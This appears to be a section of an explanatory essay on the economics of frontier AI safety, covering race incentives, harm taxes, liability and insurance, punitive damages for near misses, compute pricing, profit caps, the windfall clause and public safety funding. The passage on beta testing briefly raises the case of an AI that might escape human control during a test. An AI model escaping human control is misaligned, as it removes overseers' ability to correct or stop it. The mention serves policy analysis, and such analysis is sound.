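| A small market for the best models and a large one for "good enough" models | About 80 percent of the best performance for 10 percent of the price | Developers would have less reason to pay for the next advance |

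Cheap competition could therefore slow the race, but it could also reduce spending on safety. CNAS cites reports that safeguards use 5 to 16 percent of the computing power needed to answer customers. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies earn profit margins of about 1 percent, like grocery shops. At that margin, a company that paid for safeguards when its competitors did not could easily lose money, unless its customers were willing to pay more for them.

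Banks and hospitals risk lawsuits if an AI system fails, so CNAS expects businesses to demand more reliability than consumers do. Consumer products often make money from advertising, which rewards keeping people's attention. Governments want reliable systems but may also press developers to remove safeguards that limit military use or surveillance. In each case the market rewards developers for preventing harms that the buyer notices and bears, such as deleted files, rather than for lowering the risk to everyone.

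### Why investment is so large

Companies are spending more on AI than on almost any earlier technology, even though low appropriability should discourage investment. This is partly because a small share of an enormous gain can still be large. World output is about $110 trillion a year. If AI raised it by 10 percent and developers kept 2.2 percent of the increase, they would earn about $240 billion a year above a normal return on their investment.

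Most of the money spent on frontier AI buys chips and buildings, whose owners can charge for every hour of use. If models become cheap, people may use them more and need more chips. Nvidia's shares fell in early 2025 when DeepSeek showed that good models could require less computing power, then recovered as investors came to expect cheaper AI to increase demand for chips. Amazon or Microsoft can therefore profit from renting out computers whichever model people use, even if that model is free.

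For model developers such as Anthropic, which is counting on AI that improves itself, the hope of a much larger prize may matter more than earnings from current models. A company with a 10 percent chance of dominating a market worth $5 trillion could rationally spend up to $500 billion on the attempt, even if it expects to earn little from the models it sells now. As in a patent race, ten such companies could together spend the whole value of the prize. Some of that value would come from existing businesses, and profits that only move from one company to another can attract investment without making society richer. Software companies' shares fell sharply in early 2026 because investors expected AI to take their customers.

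Investors may also be wrong. Nvidia has put money into OpenAI under a deal that commits OpenAI to buying Nvidia's chips, and CNAS warns that such circular arrangements can make demand look stronger than it is. In October 2026, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion. Landymore notes that this was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month earlier.

Overconfident investors could partly correct the underinvestment that Arrow feared by paying for a technology whose benefits go mostly to others. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario, financiers earn poor returns while the world economy grows about sixfold. But their funding also speeds up the development of new models, and if that makes a catastrophe more likely, the public also shares the risk.

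## 2023–2026: Taxes, liability, profit limits and public funding

Besides setting a common speed limit for all developers, governments can change what each developer gains from a risky project or what it pays when the project goes wrong. Pigou's tax on harm is the oldest way to do this. With frontier AI, however, no one knows how much harm a new model will do, and developers often expect less harm than other people do.

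### Taxes before and after the harm

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) modeled both problems in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In the model, a developer chooses how novel to make an AI product. A more novel product is more useful, but its harm to outsiders is harder to predict. The developer can then release the product to everyone or first beta test it with a small group to learn about the harm. Because the developer bears only a small part of that harm, it releases some products that a social planner would test first, and keeps selling some that the planner would withdraw.

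A government can tax the harm in advance, based on the damage officials expect, or after it happens. Because the later tax equals the actual damage, it works like legal liability. Officials do not have to predict the damage, but they have to measure it and trace it to the developer responsible.

Suppose a product would earn its developer 100 and be worth 100 to its users, but has a 20 percent chance of doing 1,000 of harm. The expected harm is 200, so releasing it would leave society 100 worse off on average.

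| | Payment the developer expects | Gain the developer expects | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Tax after harm, paid in full | 200 | −100 | Withdraws |
| Tax after harm, up to the 100 earned | 20 | 80 | Releases |
| Tax after harm, paid in full, but the developer puts the chance at 5% | 50 | 50 | Releases |
| Tax in advance, up to the 100 earned | 100 | 0 | Withdraws |

The second row shows the effect of limited liability. A company can lose only what it has, so it ignores any damage beyond that. The advance tax avoids this problem. It takes all of the developer's revenue whether or not harm occurs, so a developer who would suffer even slightly from the harm prefers to withdraw.

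In a new version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) found that advance taxes still fail at the testing stage. An optimistic developer expects a beta test to go well, so it wants to include more people than the regulator would. To correct this, the regulator would have to tax optimistic developers more heavily, but then every developer would gain by pretending to be worried. Limited liability also makes tests too large. Once the tax has taken all the revenue from a test, adding more people costs the developer little or nothing.

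The best policy in the 2026 model is a limit on participation instead of a tax. If the expected harm is high, the regulator caps the number of people in the first test. After seeing the results, it either approves a general release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. The regulator needs its own estimate of the risk but does not need to know what the developer believes. This policy achieves an outcome as good as a social planner could.

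The earlier version was less favourable to the same policy because it also let the developer choose how novel to make the product. The developer chose more novelty than was best for society, since it would bear little of whatever harm remained after approval. A regulator could threaten to reject every product above the ideal level of novelty, but rejecting a useful product that had already been built would only waste it. The 2026 version takes the product as given, so it does not address this problem.

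Testing can also make ambitious products worthwhile. In a numerical example from the earlier version, a developer left alone chooses a novelty of 0.6 and releases the product to everyone, while a planner who also had to release it to everyone would choose only 0.16. A planner who can test first chooses 10.7, even though the test will show the product to be harmful nine times out of ten.

Both versions assume that a small test does little damage and that the developer can undo a release. These assumptions suit Guerreiro and colleagues' example of such a test, Project Glasswing (the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026), but not an AI that might escape human control during the test. If a release is irreversible, the regulator in the 2026 model only decides whether to allow the product, and forbids it unless its expected benefits exceed its expected harm.

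### Harm that exceeds a company's assets

Consider a developer worth $10 billion whose new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm:

**Expected harm = 1% × $5 trillion = $50 billion**

**Expected payment = 1% × $10 billion = $0.1 billion**

Even if the law makes the developer liable for all of the damage, the developer can expect to pay only 0.2 percent of the expected harm. If the possible harm were $50 trillion, the expected payment would be the same in dollars. In the first case, a developer worth $1 trillion would expect to pay $10 billion, still only a fifth of the expected harm.

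Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such defendants both take on activities they should avoid and take too little care in whatever they do. His example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear power station capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

The choice of legal rule affects how much care developers take. Suppose a safety measure would cost the AI developer $80 million and halve the risk, a benefit to society of $25 billion. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. The measure would cut the developer's expected payment from $100 million to $50 million, saving less than it costs, so the developer would not adopt it. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it was careless. If courts regard the measure as part of reasonable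 care, adopting it saves the developer the whole $100 million, which is more than the measure costs.

The negligence rule has drawbacks too. Courts have to know what reasonable care is, which is difficult when the technology is new. A careful developer pays nothing for the $25 billion of expected harm that remains, so it has no reason to abandon the project. If the measure cost $1 billion instead of $80 million, the developer would not adopt it under either rule.

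Compulsory insurance could in principle correct both mistakes. An insurer that had to cover the full $5 trillion would charge about $50 billion, and the developer would go ahead only if the project was worth that much. No developer would buy this cover voluntarily, because almost all of the premium would cover harm it would not otherwise have to pay for. But the insurer must be able to see how careful the developer is, so that it can charge less to one that adopts the safety measure. If it cannot see this, Shavell found, a fully insured company takes no care at all. The insurer must also be able to pay, and Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

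A government could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they start operating. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) noted that this may exclude companies that ought to go ahead. For example, a chemical plant might cause $2 million of damage at worst but only $100,000 on average. Its owner should be free to run it if it is worth at least $100,000 to them, even if they do not have $2 million. A requirement of $5 trillion would exclude every AI developer, and any lower figure would favour the largest developers.

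In 1986, Shavell also considered making shareholders and parent companies liable. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, so extending liability to them would put trillions of dollars at stake. Extending liability would reduce risk only if the investors could influence the developer's decisions, and it would make them less willing to invest.

### Charging for near misses

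Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants courts to make developers pay for catastrophes before they happen. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the problem that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. When a smaller accident reveals the same danger, Weil would have the court add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. In the simplest case:

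**Punitive damages = expected harm beyond the reach of compensation ÷ chance of a warning accident**

Suppose the $5 trillion disaster has a one in 100,000 chance of happening, and a smaller accident with the same cause has a 1 percent chance. The expected harm from the disaster is then about $50 million. If the court adds $5 billion after the smaller accident, the developer expects to pay $50 million, and a company worth $10 billion could afford the award. But if the disaster has a 1 percent chance, as in the original example, and a warning accident has a 20 percent chance, the award would have to be about $250 billion, and the developer would again be judgment proof.

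For this reason, Weil combines punitive damages with insurance. According to Harvard College's (2026) summary of the proposal, developers would face strict liability and have to buy more insurance as their models became more dangerous. Punitive damages would cover uninsurable risks. An article in Noema compares frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, for which American courts already impose strict liability.

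American law would have to change for this to work. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, people harmed by AI currently have to prove negligence, and the law greatly restricts punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Under that ruling, an accident that did $10 million of damage could lead to punitive damages of roughly $90 million at most, far below the $5 billion in the example.

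Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If one expert put it at one in 100,000 and another at one in 1,000, the correct awards under the two estimates would differ by a factor of 100.

Weil accepts several other limits. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he concedes that punitive damages do little about catastrophes that are not preceded by warning accidents, and that courts can't reasonably hold a lab responsible for making its rivals hurry. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he agrees that companies might prevent the warning accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. For example, a developer might stop its chatbot from helping fraudsters but do nothing about the AI agents it uses for its own research. Weil would set higher damages for accidents whose prevention would also do the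 most to prevent a catastrophe, but courts would then have to estimate another uncertain quantity.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on others. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that liability works well when developers know much more about the risks than officials do and broadly agree with them about the danger, while testing and approval work better when the two groups disagree or when developers could not pay for the harm. These criteria seem to favour approval for catastrophic risks and liability for ordinary accidents.

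A court can also order a company to stop, which works even if the company could never pay damages. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders. An order would bind only the companies in the case. The court would have to judge individual models, much as a regulator would, to permit safe work and forbid the rest.

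### Changing the price of computing power

Officials can count chips more easily than they can estimate risks. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, therefore asked whether a government could make a race safer by changing the price of computing power. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely:

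**Performance: p = B × (computing power for performance)^β**

**Odds of avoiding a disaster: s = A × (computing power for safety)^α × p^(−θ)**

A and B measure the developer's productivity. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power, and θ describes how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe.

If all developers are alike, a higher price makes the race safer only when θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and cheap chips lead developers to double both uses of computing power. Performance rises by 41 percent. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19 percent, so a tax on chips would do harm. If θ is 1.5, the odds worsen by 16 percent, and a tax would help. The government therefore has to know θ, which no one has measured for catastrophic risks.

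The government could also sell computing power cheaply to one developer. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can no longer compete, and the developer can use the extra computing power for safety. A moderate subsidy may only intensify the race, even if it goes to the more careful developer. The rival cuts corners to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to make up for the added danger. In some cases, it is safer to subsidise the *less* careful developer, because a lead gives it less reason to cut corners and its careful rival will not cut many in response.

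Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of assumptions and checked that the pattern held, but they did not prove these results. The case for a very large subsidy also assumes that better performance is useful only for winning. If customers pay more for stronger models, a subsidised developer will use some of the cheap computing power to advance faster. Such a subsidy would also create a monopoly, with all its drawbacks.

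### Limiting what the winner keeps

A smaller prize gives developers less reason to race, and officials can limit it by measuring profits without having to measure risks. But in Gan's model, a tax that takes the same share of every lab's wealth would not slow any lab down, because it would reduce the prize, the cost of waiting and the loss from a catastrophe in the same proportion. To slow the labs, the limit has to fall on the winner. If the leading lab had to give away half of the prize, the remaining prize would fall from a half to a third of what the labs keep in total. Each lab would then wait another month if waiting reduced the cumulative hazard by 5.75 percent, compared with 8.25 percent without the limit.

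OpenAI set a limit of this kind in 2019. Its first outside investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything more would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Such a cap limits returns only if the company is extremely successful, and it rises with the amount invested. At 100 times, investors could keep up to $100 billion on a $1 billion investment and $5 trillion on a $50 billion investment. OpenAI said it expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

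In May 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would replace its profit caps with ordinary shares. He argued that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many AGI companies. When OpenAI completed the change that October, the nonprofit received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

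The change gave the nonprofit a share of an ordinary success, but it also took away most of the nonprofit's claim to an extraordinary one. Suppose the caps had allowed investors $1 trillion in total and the company became worth $10 trillion. The nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules, but its 26 percent stake would be worth $2.6 trillion. The race models also imply the opposite of Altman's reason for the change, because a cap slows a race most when there are several competitors. But the cap would have to apply to all of them, since a company that caps returns while its rivals do not will struggle to attract investors.

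OpenAI also became a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic already was. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This protects directors who give up profit for safety but doesn't specify how much they should give up. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, not the outsiders who bear the risk. OpenAI went further by agreeing with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would disregard shareholders' returns in decisions about safety and security, although this did not reduce what a cautious decision would cost the company.

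In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profit. In their illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing from annual profit below 0.1 percent of world output. It gives 1 percent of profit between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profit between 1 and 10 percent, and half of any profit above that. With world output at $110 trillion, a company that made $2 trillion in a year would give away about $190 billion.

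The promise costs little now, because few companies expect such large profits, and they can all sign before anyone knows who will win. By the time payment is due, the winner may be able to move its profits elsewhere or be too powerful for a court to control. The company in the example would keep about nine-tenths of its profit. On this schedule, the clause would spread the gains from AI more widely but do little to slow a race.

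### Paying for safety research

Governments can fund safety work that companies cannot charge for because it benefits too many people. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, examines this case. Countries, like companies, can free-ride, since each benefits from safety work that others pay for.

A large country may still gain enough from research to pay for it alone. Suppose research that costs $10 billion would reduce risks by an amount worth $60 billion to the world, including $15 billion to Americans and $0.5 billion to one AI company. The company would not pay for it, but the American government could pay for all of it and leave its citizens better off.

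Blomquist and colleagues point out that different kinds of safety need different amounts of cooperation. Only one team has to find a better method for checking an AI's behaviour, because everyone can then use it. Preventing accidents may instead depend on the least careful developer in the world, whose behaviour would not change if the best laboratories got more money.

Funders also have to avoid paying for faster progress by mistake. They can usually separate monitoring tools, safety tests and emergency plans from work on stronger models. But research that makes AI more reliable or easier to supervise often also makes it more useful, and companies can describe ordinary product development as safety to qualify for money. Companies may do less safety research of their own if funders require them to share their results. Blomquist and colleagues add that leading developers may feel less responsible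 for safety if everyone is responsible for it.

Dedicated funding for AI safety has been tiny beside total spending on AI. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, one of the largest private funders of AI safety, offered $40 million for technical research. That July, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, started a £15 million fund for alignment research, with support from partners including Anthropic and Amazon. The OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion in October 2025, but this also has to pay for medical research. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026. Jones's rough lower bound for worthwhile safety spending, 1.8 percent of national income, would come to more than $500 billion a year in the United States.

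Companies sometimes provide a public good themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with the operating system kernel seL4, which took 20 person-years to verify. Anyone who uses the libraries benefits without paying Anthropic, though the company may still profit from more secure software in its own systems and from publicity for Claude.

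AI could therefore make some safety work cheap enough for companies to give away. But the proofs cover specific properties, such as the absence of memory errors on inputs up to a certain size, and do not show that an AI model itself is safe. Companies also have the most reason to choose public goods that advertise their products.

### When intervention could make things worse

Demsetz's warning against comparing real markets with ideal governments applies to all of these policies. Wallsten, Lam and Lovin (2025), of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argue in *Comments filed with the Office of Science and Technology Policy* that very little evidence exists about what to regulate in AI, or even whether to regulate it. They oppose rules against harms that no one has shown to be likely, and expect officials to choose badly if they try to pick the best technology. Between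 January 2024 and early March 2025, American legislators introduced more than 1,400 AI bills, which could leave companies facing conflicting rules.

Wallsten and colleagues also criticise officials for using computing power to decide which models to regulate. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later cancelled, set a threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. Later evidence supports their criticism, since a rule based on this threshold would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it trained them with fewer operations and that some of them advanced the frontier.

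Their argument about catastrophes is weaker. They describe these as potentially very costly but very unlikely, but also say that no reliable estimate exists for either the cost or the probability. Without a reliable estimate of the probability, officials cannot assume it is very low. Wallsten and colleagues want governments to study such risks before making rules, but waiting is dangerous if the first clear evidence could be the catastrophe itself. Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports caution for a similar reason, because some adopters cannot switch back after the harm appears.

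Wallsten and colleagues also doubt that companies invest too little in AI research overall, and think companies may have invested too much. This view is compatible with public funding for safety, because a market can spend too much on AI in total and still too little on making it safe. Wallsten and colleagues support government and university research, and note that DARPA, the American military's research agency, led early work on neural networks. They also want the government to develop better ways to measure AI, which regulators would need for most of the policies described here.

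The greater the danger, the more mistakes a regulator can make and still do more good than harm. Suppose companies want to release ten AI systems, of which nine would each benefit society by 80 and one would do harm of 500. A regulator who blocks the harmful one does more good than harm even after wrongly blocking six of the others. If the harm were only 100, wrongly blocking two would make society worse off than if the regulator had blocked nothing.

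Regulators may make more of these mistakes than they need to, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but seldom notices a useful product they kept off the market. Guerreiro and colleagues also warn of regulatory capture. Approval systems carry more of this risk than research grants do, because a captured regulator could shut out the leading companies' competitors, while a bad grant wastes money.
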